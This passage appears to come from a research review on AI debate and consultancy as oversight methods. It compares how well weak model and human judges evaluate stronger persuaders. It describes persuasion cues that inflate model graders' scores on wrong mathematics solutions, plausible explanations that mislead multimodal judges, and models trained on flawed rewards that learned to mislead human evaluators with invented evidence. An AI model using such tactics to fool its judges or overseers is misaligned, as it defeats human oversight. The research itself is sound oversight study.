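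Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates on closed tasks in which the judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, had chosen the wrong answer. Twelve were about deductions, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error. The debater with the right answer had often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the point. The other 12 debates were about common misconceptions. In six, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the wrong answer won by choosing an interpretation that suited its case. Only one debate was impossible to decide without outside information. Most of the judge's mistakes were therefore failures to assess arguments it had already been given.

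Letting judges reason in writing before the verdict either made no significant difference or lowered accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges followed their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Extra rounds, worked examples in the judge's prompt, and choosing the most persuasive of four arguments had little effect.

Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a weaker effect that depended on the task. They had Gemini Pro 1.5 judge five debaters, each making only an opening argument. On reading tasks, the judge's accuracy rose modestly with the debaters' Elo ratings. On closed tasks, there was no clear trend, and the debaters were closer together in both rating and judge accuracy. Debaters did better with the right answer on both types of task, but on closed tasks this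 advantage did not clearly grow with their rating. The effect was probably stronger on reading tasks because the judge could not see the text and so depended more on what the debaters found in it.

*Inference-only debate experiments using math problems* (2024) reports similar results for school mathematics, with seven debaters and four judges, including GPT-4o. Debate was only slightly better than consultancy and did not consistently improve on unaided judging. More persuasive debaters did not make the judges more accurate. Judges also tended to favour debaters related to them. The GPT-3.5 judge sided most often with the GPT-3.5 debater, and the Llama 2 judge with a larger Llama 2 model. A debater's rating therefore depends partly on its resemblance to the judge, which is one reason ratings from model judges may not predict how well a debater persuades people.

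### When the persuader chooses its own answer

When a coin toss assigns the answer, a model defends false answers much more often than it would if it chose for itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only the consultancies in which the model was assigned the answer it would have chosen. Those answers were right 88% of the time on reading tasks, 84% on closed tasks and 71% on image questions.

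These consultants were about as convincing to judges when wrong as when right. In the corresponding debates, where an opponent had to argue against the model's choice, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected more right ones. On reading tasks, judges were more accurate overall with consultancy. On closed and image tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well with either protocol, while weaker judges did better with consultancy.

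When a model is usually right, catching more of its mistakes barely changes the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right 84% of the time and a judge accepts 95% of its answers, right or wrong. The judge is then about 81% accurate, although it catches only 5% of the mistakes. If an opponent leads the judge to accept 88% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, the judge catches ten times as many mistakes, but its accuracy rises only to 82%.

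### A proposer and a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* lets both sides choose their positions. One copy of a strong model, the proposer, writes a solution to a problem. A second copy, the critic, decides whether to agree with it. Both then defend their positions for two rounds, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. In the consultancy condition, the proposer defends the solution without a critic. In a third condition, the judge sees only the problem and the solution. The judge always has the full problem, so the critic can help only by pointing out something the judge missed.

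The code problems came from programming contests, and hidden tests determined whether a solution was correct. The logic problems came from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. Elasky and colleagues added competition mathematics in a forum summary they rewrote in June 2026.

They score judges by macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they calculate

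F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions. Each F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For incorrect solutions, precision is the share of the judge's "incorrect" verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of incorrect solutions that the judge identifies. The same definitions apply to correct solutions. If 60.8% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has 60.8% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.378, because the F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

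The table gives macro-F1 in the three conditions, and the change in ordinary accuracy from consultancy to debate.

| Task | Persuader / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
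| Code | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 (not significant) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 (not significant) |

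Debate was significantly better than consultancy in five of the eight comparisons. It did not significantly help Qwen3-4B, the smallest judge, on either task. It significantly helped gpt-oss-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on mathematics but not on code.

In mathematics, all three judges scored lower when a consultant defended its own solution than when they saw the solution alone. With debate, gpt-oss-20B only matched its solution-alone score, and Qwen3-4B still fell below its own. On logic, and on code with the larger Qwen judge, debate raised scores well above the solution-alone level.

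Most of the improvement came from judges catching more wrong solutions. Gemini 3 Flash approved a wrong solution in 18.3% of all logic problems in consultancy and 8.3% in debate. For Opus 4.5, the share fell from 27.7% to 18.5%, and for the larger Qwen judge on code, it fell from 16.0% to 8.7%. None of the three rejected more correct solutions in debate.

The judge did not have to be good at solving the problems. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles on its own, but it judged correctly about 92% of the time after a debate. Checking a proposed rule against the example grids is easier than finding the rule.

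### An earlier result in the other direction

Three months before that paper, Elasky and Nakasako published mostly negative results with weaker models. The persuaders were GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-8B, and the judges were GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B. Judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions and more accurate in only one. Showing the judge the solutions without arguments worked at least as well as either protocol in nearly every condition.

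The worst result came when two GPT-5-mini proposers debated their own programs and both programs were wrong. The judge, GPT-5-nano, reached the right verdict 11% of the time after a debate and 62% of the time after hearing two separate consultants. Elasky and Nakasako attributed this to the judge seeing two confident debaters answer each other's objections and concluding that at least one must be right. The usual debate experiments don't test for this mistake because they give the judge one true and one false answer.

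Faulty answer keys may have contributed to the high rate of false approvals. An appendix to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* attributes the rate to errors in BigCodeBench, the collection of programming tasks used in the experiment. Elasky and Nakasako had already repaired some of the tasks, but a later review found problems in 646 of the original 1,140. One task said that a range of dates included both ends, so 1 to 10 January should give ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, and the judge approved them. Under the answer key, this counted as the debaters misleading the judge, although all three had read the instructions correctly.

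In ARC-AGI, an earlier set of grid puzzles, a solution must match an exact grid, so faulty answer keys cannot explain the results. Debate won only one comparison, after the persuaders had selected the best of four speeches. The difference between the two studies therefore probably also reflects the models' ability.

### Checking an argument or taking it on trust

The judges' solve rates do not explain which of them benefited. Qwen3-4B could solve 52% of the code problems, while Gemini 3 Flash could solve a much smaller share of the logic puzzles. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions instead. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check what the critic says. On code, the critics for gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-4B were about as good at recognizing correct solutions as the judges were with the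 solution alone, so the critics could add little.

To see whether judges checked the arguments, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal had Claude Opus classify whether the reasoning behind correct verdicts included some of the judge's own work, such as tracing a program or building a counterexample. The three judges that gained on logic and code did such work in 91% to 100% of debates with a full exchange or only the critic's opening. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 67% to 82% without a critic and 16% to 31% with one. For Qwen3-4B, it was 61% to 67% without a critic and 25% to 53% with one. With a critic present, these two judges more often summarised the two sides' arguments. No person checked Claude's classifications, so the size of the drop for gpt-oss-20B is more informative than the exact rates.

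Two code problems illustrate the difference. In one, a program had to build a tree whose branches had a given total size. The smallest possible total for n points is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. When the larger Qwen judge saw the program without a critique, it traced the code through the examples in the problem statement, found no errors and approved it. After the critic pointed out the limit, the judge derived the limit itself, tried its own three-point case and saw the program fail.

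The other problem suggests that a judge may write out a check without carrying it out. The program printed 4 for an input of zero, but the right output was 1. The critic said that the program failed on zero. The gpt-oss judge then wrote a table of test cases in which the program printed 1 for that input, and it attributed this result to a special rule that the program did not contain. It approved the program with 99% confidence.

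More capable judges may also rely on the critic more than their written checks suggest. Elasky and colleagues found that judges' recall was lower when the critic was wrong than when it was right, falling from 0.90 to 0.56 for gpt-oss-20B, from 0.78 to 0.52 for Qwen3-4B, and from 0.88 to 0.47 for the larger Qwen judge, which had appeared to check nearly everything. They conclude that the judges were probably just approving the critic's verdict much of the time. But a critic is more likely to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would do worse anyway. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the judge a deliberately wrong critique of a solution it normally assesses correctly. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in every pair, so they may have tended to miss the same errors.

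A more capable judge does not always gain more from debate. On code, replacing the 35B Qwen judge with the 122B model raised macro-F1 in consultancy from 0.69 to 0.81 but left it at about 0.84 in debate, so the advantage of debate shrank from 14 points to 3. The advantage also depended on the prompt. With simpler instructions, it was 7 points for the smaller judge and a non-significant 2 points for the larger. Kenton and colleagues' results on closed tasks suggest the same pattern, since neither the weakest judge nor the strongest benefited, perhaps because the weakest could not use the arguments and the strongest did not need them.

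The critic's first statement accounted for nearly all of the gain. Removing the later rounds made no significant difference to the judges that benefited on logic and code. Adding a second, independent consultant gave the judges more advocacy, but not the reason they needed to doubt the solution. It did not close the gap to debate in either code comparison where the researchers tried it, and it made Qwen3-4B significantly worse.

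### Is it debate, and does the score favour it?

In the forum discussion, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 experiment with human judges, objected that the format is not adversarial. The critic may agree with the proposer and never has to defend a falsehood, so Michael considers the format closer to an elaborate grading system than to debate. Elasky and colleagues accept that it is collaborative. They chose it to allow the fairest possible comparison with a consultant that picks its own answer, and they plan to train models in both collaborative and competitive versions.

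This objection affects the question of who is easier to mislead. A judge that trusts the critic does well as long as the critic is trying to be right, but could do very badly against a critic that is trying to win. These experiments do not test the second case.

Michael also worried that macro-F1 is biased towards debate. Judges approve more solutions in consultancy, and the score is lower for a judge that leans towards one verdict, even if it is only guessing. He said that a judge that approves half of all solutions at random would score 0.50, and one that approves 90% at random would score 0.18. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, the second judge would score about 0.40, so the bias exists but is smaller than he suggested.

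Elasky and colleagues replied with a calculation for the larger Qwen pair on code. The judge approved 79.0% of solutions in debate and 86.4% in consultancy. Random judges with those approval rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about 1 point, compared with the 14 points they had observed. They also published the changes in accuracy shown in the table above, along with balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and incorrect solutions:

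balanced accuracy = (share of correct solutions approved + share of incorrect solutions rejected) / 2

A judge that guesses scores 50% on balanced accuracy, however often it approves. Balanced accuracy rose significantly in the same five comparisons. The gains were 13 to 14 points on logic and for the larger Qwen judge on code, and about 6 points for the two judges that improved on mathematics.

The reply shows that debate helped these judges distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but Michael's concern still applies to the size of the effect. For the larger Qwen judge on mathematics, macro-F1 rose by 15.5 points, balanced accuracy by 6.3 and ordinary accuracy by only 2.5.

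### What a judge can use

These results suggest that a judge gains when a persuader supplies something that the judge lacks and can check. A verified quotation from a hidden story meets both conditions, as does a counterexample that the judge can run through a program. On easy closed tasks, the judge often already has everything it needs. When a judge cannot follow the argument, as with Gemma 7B, or does not try to, as with gpt-oss-20B on code, its accuracy depends on whether the persuader it believes is right.

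This explanation is tentative because the tasks differ in many ways besides how easy it is to check an argument, and each pair of models covered only one or two kinds of task. Still, it suggests measuring how well human judges can check the arguments they are shown. Someone who can't read code may be no better than a weak model at using a counterexample, while a programmer with enough time could test it. The gap between human and model judges could therefore reverse depending on the task and the people chosen.

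### Tasks without a human comparison

Khan and colleagues compared people and models on stories, Rahman and colleagues on claims about COVID-19 and climate, and Carro and colleagues on science and technology. None of the debate and consultancy experiments described so far put both kinds of judge side by side on the following tasks:

- **Mathematics**, from school problems to competition questions.
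- **Computer programs.** Wen and colleagues had people assess programs, but not through debate or consultancy.
- **Formal deduction and grid puzzles.** These need little specialist knowledge, so ordinary participants could judge them.
- **Questions about images**, where even the evidence from model judges comes from one dataset and one judge.
- **Graduate-level science questions**, on which the result might depend heavily on whether the human judges were experts.
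- **Open-ended work**, such as research proposals, experimental designs and creative writing. The experiments with model judges avoided these tasks too, because they have no simple answer key.

Kenton and colleagues recommended a study with human judges, and were unsure whether people could follow the arguments of a system much more capable than they are. Much of the material for such a study on code and logic is already public. The archive for *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes saved outputs from each round, so an experimenter could show people the same solutions and arguments that the models judged.

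## Are people and models misled by the same things?

### Equal accuracy, different errors

After debates about COVID-19 claims, people and GPT-4o each judged correctly about 70% of the time, but they were often right about different claims. Rahman and colleagues had the model judge the same claims as people, under the same protocol, and the verdicts matched in only 67.9% of cases.

On a true-or-false claim, two judges agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their accuracies are a and b, and both are right on a share x of the claims, then both are wrong on a share 1 − a − b + x, so

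agreement = 1 − a − b + 2x

With a = 70.1%, b = 69.8% and agreement of 67.9%, x is 53.9%. The table shows what this means for 100 claims.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 54 | 16 |
| Person wrong | 16 | 14 |

People and the model each got 30 of the 100 claims wrong, and each was right about 16 of the claims the other got wrong. They agreed on 68 claims and were both wrong about 14 of them. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 58 and both be wrong about 9. If they always failed on the same claims, they would agree on nearly all 100. The correlation between their errors is about 0.24, lower than the 0.39 that Kohli found among nine models on a different task. A supervisor who accepted a verdict only when a person and the model agreed would be right about those claims 79% of the time, but would need another way to settle the remaining third.

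In consultancy, the verdicts of people and GPT-4o matched 52.2% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance. People accepted the consultant's answer in about 73% of their sessions. If the consultants defended the same answers to both, a model that always accepted those answers would have matched people about 73% of the time, so GPT-4o must have rejected some answers that people accepted. Giving the model a participant's persona raised agreement in consultancy to 64.7%, but made little difference in debate (66.1%).

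These figures should be compared with the rate at which two people agree about the same claim, which may not be much higher. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, asked two law graduates to compare 180 pairs of AI-written legal arguments. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side of a case, and the graduates chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on only 100 pairs, or 56%.

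Both graduates rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, and the model judges also found them the most persuasive. The model judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate ranked it last. This suggests the models responded to something the graduates did not value. However, the graduates were predicting which argument would persuade, while the models were deciding cases after reading both sides. Chance could also explain part of the difference in rankings, since there were only two graduates and they often disagreed.

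### How each kind of judge failed on the hidden stories

To find out why model judges made errors, Khan and colleagues changed one feature of the debate and checked whether the verdict changed. For human judges, they read the transcripts and the judges' explanations after each wrong verdict.

To test the effect of length, Khan and colleagues told Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo to write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and entered the six debaters in a tournament. The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave higher ratings to debaters with longer arguments. The researchers attribute this to a preference for length, even over better arguments. But a longer argument can contain more evidence, so some of the advantage may have been deserved.

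Researchers tested the effect of position by swapping answers A and B and running the judgement again. GPT-3.5-Turbo was the most affected. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when the swap changed its verdict, but in a quarter of those cases it was still more than 98% sure. Low confidence is therefore not a dependable sign that position has decided the verdict.

The study describes people's position bias as minimal compared with the models' bias in one place and as similar to GPT-4-Turbo's in another. In both accounts, the bias was larger when people had to guess without reading any arguments.

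Khan and colleagues classify their model judges' trust in unverified quotations as sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what a speaker says. The closest human error was believing a wrong consultant without plausible evidence, which contributed to 14% of human judges' errors in consultancy.

People got 161 of 953 verdicts wrong. The table shows the main contributing causes. A wrong verdict could have several causes, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

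| Cause | Share of errors in consultancy | Share of errors in debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get the key evidence from a wrong consultant | 74% | – |
| Correct side chose its quotations badly | 13% | 67% |
| Correct debater did not answer its opponent adequately | – | 26% |
| Correct answer was hard to show with quotations | 5% | 26% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% |
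| Judge relied on a mistaken intuition | 3% | 5% |
| Judge made an invalid logical step | 4% | 2% |

Most of these errors began with what the persuaders wrote or left out. A judge who asks a consultant for contrary evidence and receives none cannot tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists. A debate judge also cannot weigh a decisive passage that the correct debater never quoted. Both problems would probably mislead a model too, since it could not see the story either.

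Inattention is more likely to be a mainly human weakness. It contributed to a quarter of people's errors when judging debates, or about 3% of all the debates they judged. Faulty logic contributed to very few of their errors. Kenton and colleagues examined a set of wrong verdicts that their model judge gave on formal deductions, and found faulty logic behind nearly all of them. However, formal deductions require much more logic than questions about a story, so this difference may come from the task.

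The two methods also reveal different kinds of error. Researchers have to read a transcript to notice that a crucial quotation was missing, and they have to swap the debaters' places to see whether the judge would then choose the other answer. The absence of position bias from the list of human errors is therefore no evidence that people are free of it. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the transcripts that people had read, so researchers could compare the verdicts on each debate to see how many errors people and the model shared.

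People also differed from one another, and the same misleading case fooled some but not others. Their accuracy varied most when a consultant defended the wrong answer, while debate reduced the differences between judges.

GPT-3.5-Turbo became less accurate after training on human judges' written reasoning. If people and models assessed arguments in similar ways, one might expect that training to help. Khan and colleagues suspect that imitating the judges kept the model from learning to deliberate for itself. The explanations may also have left out much of what led people to their verdicts.

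They also tried to help model judges by adding solved examples to the prompt. They expected that debates people had judged wrongly would be especially useful, but these worked no better than others with up to four examples, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy began to fall with more than four.

### Tests of the same cue on both kinds of judge

The clearest comparison would give people and models the same answers to judge, with and without a misleading cue. Chen and colleagues made an early attempt in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024). According to the summary in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), they found that judges could overlook misinformation and be influenced by signs of authority and by formatting. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) said that a comprehensive comparison of the two was still missing. It also noted that they may differ because of a human bias, so a model that disagrees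 with people is not necessarily wrong.

Models and people differ most sharply in how they judge expressions of uncertainty. In *Are LLM-judges robust to expressions of uncertainty?* (2024), Lee and colleagues studied answers containing phrases that signal how sure the writer is. *Faithful or Fabricated?* reports that models penalised expressions of uncertainty and people did not. A model judge could favour a confident wrong answer over a correct one that admits doubt. In a debate, this would put an honest debater at a disadvantage whenever the evidence is incomplete.

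Length also appears to influence models more than people, though the evidence is less direct. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), people and model judges rated how verbose the same responses were. Their ratings correlated with actual length at 0.87 for models and 0.44 for people. Models therefore relied more on length, but the raters were assessing verbosity, not quality, so the result does not show that they preferred longer responses.

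In Khan and colleagues' experiment, both sides in a debate had the same length limit, so people were not asked to choose between a long argument and a short one. One trial batch compared debates with arguments of 80 to 110 words to debates with arguments of 300 to 350 words. Of the 16 judges who answered a questionnaire, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge. They may have liked the length, or they may have needed more evidence.

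*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and models judge the overall quality of 631 speeches about public controversies. Fifteen experienced annotators had already rated each speech from 1 to 5 as an opening speech in support of its topic, and the researchers had 23 models rate the same speeches. Some models agreed with individual annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, and the stronger models ranked the sources of the speeches in much the same order as people did.

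People and models gave different scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B, one of the stronger judges, gave speeches by expert human debaters an average of about 4, as people did. But it gave speeches by GPT-2, a language model from 2019, about 1.5, almost two points less than people did. Perhaps GPT-2's speeches were fluent but poorly reasoned, and people were more forgiving of that than Qwen-72B was.

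Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that stronger models exaggerate differences in quality, and that averaging several people's ratings smooths out extreme scores. Averaging would narrow the spread between individual speeches, but would not by itself raise a group's mean by two points. Since these speeches have no correct answer, the scores cannot be used to tell which judges were mistaken. Five model judges later rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of the human experts, but no people rated the GPT-4.1 speeches, so whether people would agree is unknown.

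### Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematics solutions

Mathematics has clearer answers than public controversies, so it is easier to tell when wording has misled a judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to questions from six mathematics datasets. They then added persuasive sentences without changing the mathematics. Fourteen language models scored each solution from 0 to 5.

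The table covers the four judges with full scores in the main results: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and two sizes of Qwen2.5. Four judges and six datasets give 24 cases for each technique. The last column is calculated from the published changes.

| Technique | Added message | Cases with a higher score | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar reasoning before | 22 | +3.2% |
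| Reciprocity | The writer's effort deserves recognition | 23 | +2.2% |
| Identity | A logical model will naturally agree | 20 | +1.8% |
| Authority | An expert has checked the solution | 18 | +1.5% |
| Flattery | The judge has the expertise to see its merits | 16 | +0.4% |
| Majority | Most people agree with the solution | 11 | −0.7% |
| Pity | The writer worked under difficult conditions | 7 | −1.0% |

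Hwang and colleagues report average increases only for the cases in which the score rose. By that measure, even pity raised scores by 0.9%, although it lowered them in most cases. Across all cases, some techniques worked fairly reliably and others backfired. GPT-4o's scores fell by 2.6% to 6.5% on all six datasets when it was told that most people agreed with the solution.

The effects were small. A 3.2% increase on a score of 3.5 is about a tenth of a point. But a persuader can choose the techniques that work and combine them. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge, combining consistency with identity raised scores by 5.8% to 10.6%, depending on the dataset. When this judge compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, adding the consistency message to one solution raised that solution's share of wins from 36% to 42%.

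Larger models were not consistently harder to influence. Telling the Qwen judge to ignore attempts at persuasion reduced some effects but not others. Asking it to explain its reasoning first tended to make it easier to influence, because the persuasive language appeared in its explanation.

People checked that the solutions had traceable reasoning, but did not grade them with and without the added sentences. Hwang and colleagues suggest that people may be better trained to discount such tactics, but did not test this. A test on people would also require rewriting the identity message, since it appeals to the judge's design as a model.

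Other tests of such cues have used only models. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), model judges favoured responses labelled as written by an expert over those labelled as written by an ordinary person, and favoured those labelled as written by a language model least. They also favoured responses labelled as new. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 biases and found an overall bias rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 11.8% for DeepSeek-R1. Position bias was 52.8% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and below 10% for the other two. Findings about older judges, such as those in Khan and colleagues' study, may therefore exaggerate how easily newer models are misled by simple cues.

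### Plausible explanations of images

A judge may resist flattery and still believe a plausible explanation. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that can read images. Each judge saw an image, a question and a proposed answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. The 180 main questions concerned medical images, charts and pictures that tend to make models describe things that are not there. GPT-5.4 mini had answered 84 correctly and 96 incorrectly.

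The judge saw only the answer in one condition, and in others also saw an explanation of 80 to 100 words. The explanation could be a plain justification, the reasoning that had produced the answer, or a version rewritten with one of 41 persuasion techniques. For example, a plain justification for a wrong answer about a chart might trace a line to its end point and misidentify the country it represents.

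Plain justifications reduced rejection of wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, the original reasoning by 13.8 and the persuasive versions by 12.5. Judges also rejected fewer correct answers. To separate a greater willingness to accept answers from a poorer ability to tell right from wrong, Cai and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

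c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

Here z converts a proportion into the corresponding value on a standard normal curve. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means it accepts answers more readily. The table shows d′ and c calculated from the average rejection rates.

| | Answer only | With plain justification |
|---|---|---|
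| Wrong answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% |
| d′ | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| c | −0.46 | −0.84 |

The justifications made the judges more trusting without making them clearly better or worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Cai and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they calculated the measures for each judge separately. Accuracy alone would hide most of the effect, since it fell by less than 2 points. The judges accepted more wrong answers, but they also accepted more correct ones, which offset most of the loss.

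The wording of the explanations made little difference. Explanations that used more rhetoric were no more persuasive, and threats worked about as well as dense factual information. Screening out emotional or manipulative language would therefore do little to reduce the danger. But the explanation did have to support the answer. Generic text made judges slightly less willing to accept answers, and an explanation written for a different question made them much less willing.

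Judges could be misled even about questions they could answer themselves. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2% correctly on average, but persuasive explanations lowered their rate of rejecting wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

The effect varied greatly between models. The open-weight judges' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points on average, but the rate rose for two proprietary judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when they came without an explanation and 67.7% when they came with a plain justification. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but it raised the rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points for one model and lowered it by 1 point for another.

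Four people checked a sample of 60 items. They rated the plausible explanations 4.5 out of 5 for coherence and the generic and borrowed ones 1.9. They did not judge the proposed answers with and without explanations, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have been swayed as much. There is reason to expect some effect, because in the consultancies about COVID-19 people accepted 63% of the wrong answers that consultants defended. But those consultants had three rounds to make their case, and the judges had no image to check it against.

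### Which cues mislead which judge

| Cue or problem | Model judges | Human judges | Where the evidence points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted uncertainty | Penalise it | Do not penalise it | Mainly models |
| Position of an answer or argument | Strong effect on older and smaller models, weaker on some newer ones | Some effect, of disputed size | Both, but especially weaker models |
| One-sided case that omits key evidence | Misled | Misled | Both |
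| Overlooked evidence in a transcript | No comparable count | A quarter of errors in debate | Possibly people |
| Fluent speech with weak arguments | Low scores | Higher scores | Possibly people |
| Greater length | Higher ratings for longer debaters | No direct test of preference | Untested on people |
| Persuasive phrases in wrong mathematics | Small average effects, in both directions | Not tested on these items | Untested on people |
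| Plausible explanation of an image | About 13 points fewer wrong answers rejected | Not tested on these items | Untested on people |

The evidence that any weakness is mainly human is the least secure. Researchers found inattention in people's errors by reading their explanations, but no one has classified GPT-4-Turbo's errors on the same transcripts that way. People rated the speeches more generously than models did, but this doesn't show that they would have believed a false conclusion. Admitted uncertainty is the only cue in the table for which a direct comparison shows a clear difference between people and models, and the models had the weakness.

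## What happens when the persuader is trained against its judge?

Experimenters chose and inserted most of the misleading cues discussed in the last section. Most of the persuaders described earlier had not been trained against their judge, and at best a scoring model picked the most convincing of several drafts. A persuader in training learns from the judge's verdicts which arguments win, which puts the judge under much more pressure. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for this kind of training.

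### How training finds a judge's errors

Choosing the best of several drafts can only find arguments that the model already writes fairly often. Suppose one in 1,000 of the model's arguments contains a trick that the judge wrongly trusts. The chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains it is 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The chance is the same for the next question, because choosing among drafts does not change the model.

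Training changes the model after every batch of verdicts. In a simplified version, each update multiplies the odds that an argument contains the trick:

odds after t updates = starting odds × e^(ηdt)

Here d is the average reward for arguments with the trick minus the average for those without it, and η is the size of each training step. If ηd is 0.1, the trick appears in 13% of arguments after 50 updates and in 96% after 100. Random errors leave d at zero on average, but even a small consistent error compounds.

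Voudouris, Witte and Akata apply this concern to debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, they argue that what matters is how the judge handles the worst claims a debater could reach. The debaters in Carro and colleagues' experiment defended fixed statements and were not trained against the judge, so the experiment measured average performance rather than the worst case that training searches for.

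### Persuaders trained on stand-ins for human raters

In 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether such training makes people easier to mislead. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, small and outdated by current standards. One answered questions about QuALITY stories and argued for its answer. The other wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS collection.

No person scored the answers during training, because that would have cost too much. For the stories, Wen and colleagues built two reward models. They trained one on human verdicts that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the other on the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing models' replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem. People in a pilot study had checked programs in a similar way, writing only 2.4 simple tests on average. The test-based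 reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people's verdicts.

The final judges were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question and could consult the story, and 10 engineering and computer science students, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. They judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
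|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of Khan and colleagues' judges | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, model of Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The first column of results covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed cannot explain the increase. The judges spent at least as long on the later answers, so reduced effort cannot explain it either. After training, the model's wrong arguments contradicted themselves less often and used more believable evidence, some of it invented. Its wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the tests that people wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem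 therefore seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

Researchers dispute how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model saw only a few hundred tokens of each story during training. GPT-4o judged 86% to 88% of the questions unanswerable from what remained, so the model had little chance of learning to answer correctly. The reward models never saw the story, so they could only respond to how convincing an argument sounded. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

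Chandna and colleagues repeated the training in one of the three settings, the one with Chatbot Arena preferences. They used a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy hardly rose above chance, but it did not fall as the reward increased. They did not repeat the human study. Chandna and colleagues report that Wen and colleagues regard the limited information as part of the design, since human evaluators also work with limited information.

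The criticism doesn't change the finding that people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models, even though they had the story or could run the program. But it means the experiment shows only what can happen when a persuader cannot learn the task and its reward cannot detect the truth. Training with a reward model that has access to the evidence may produce a much smaller effect, or none.

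### Does what fools a model also fool people?

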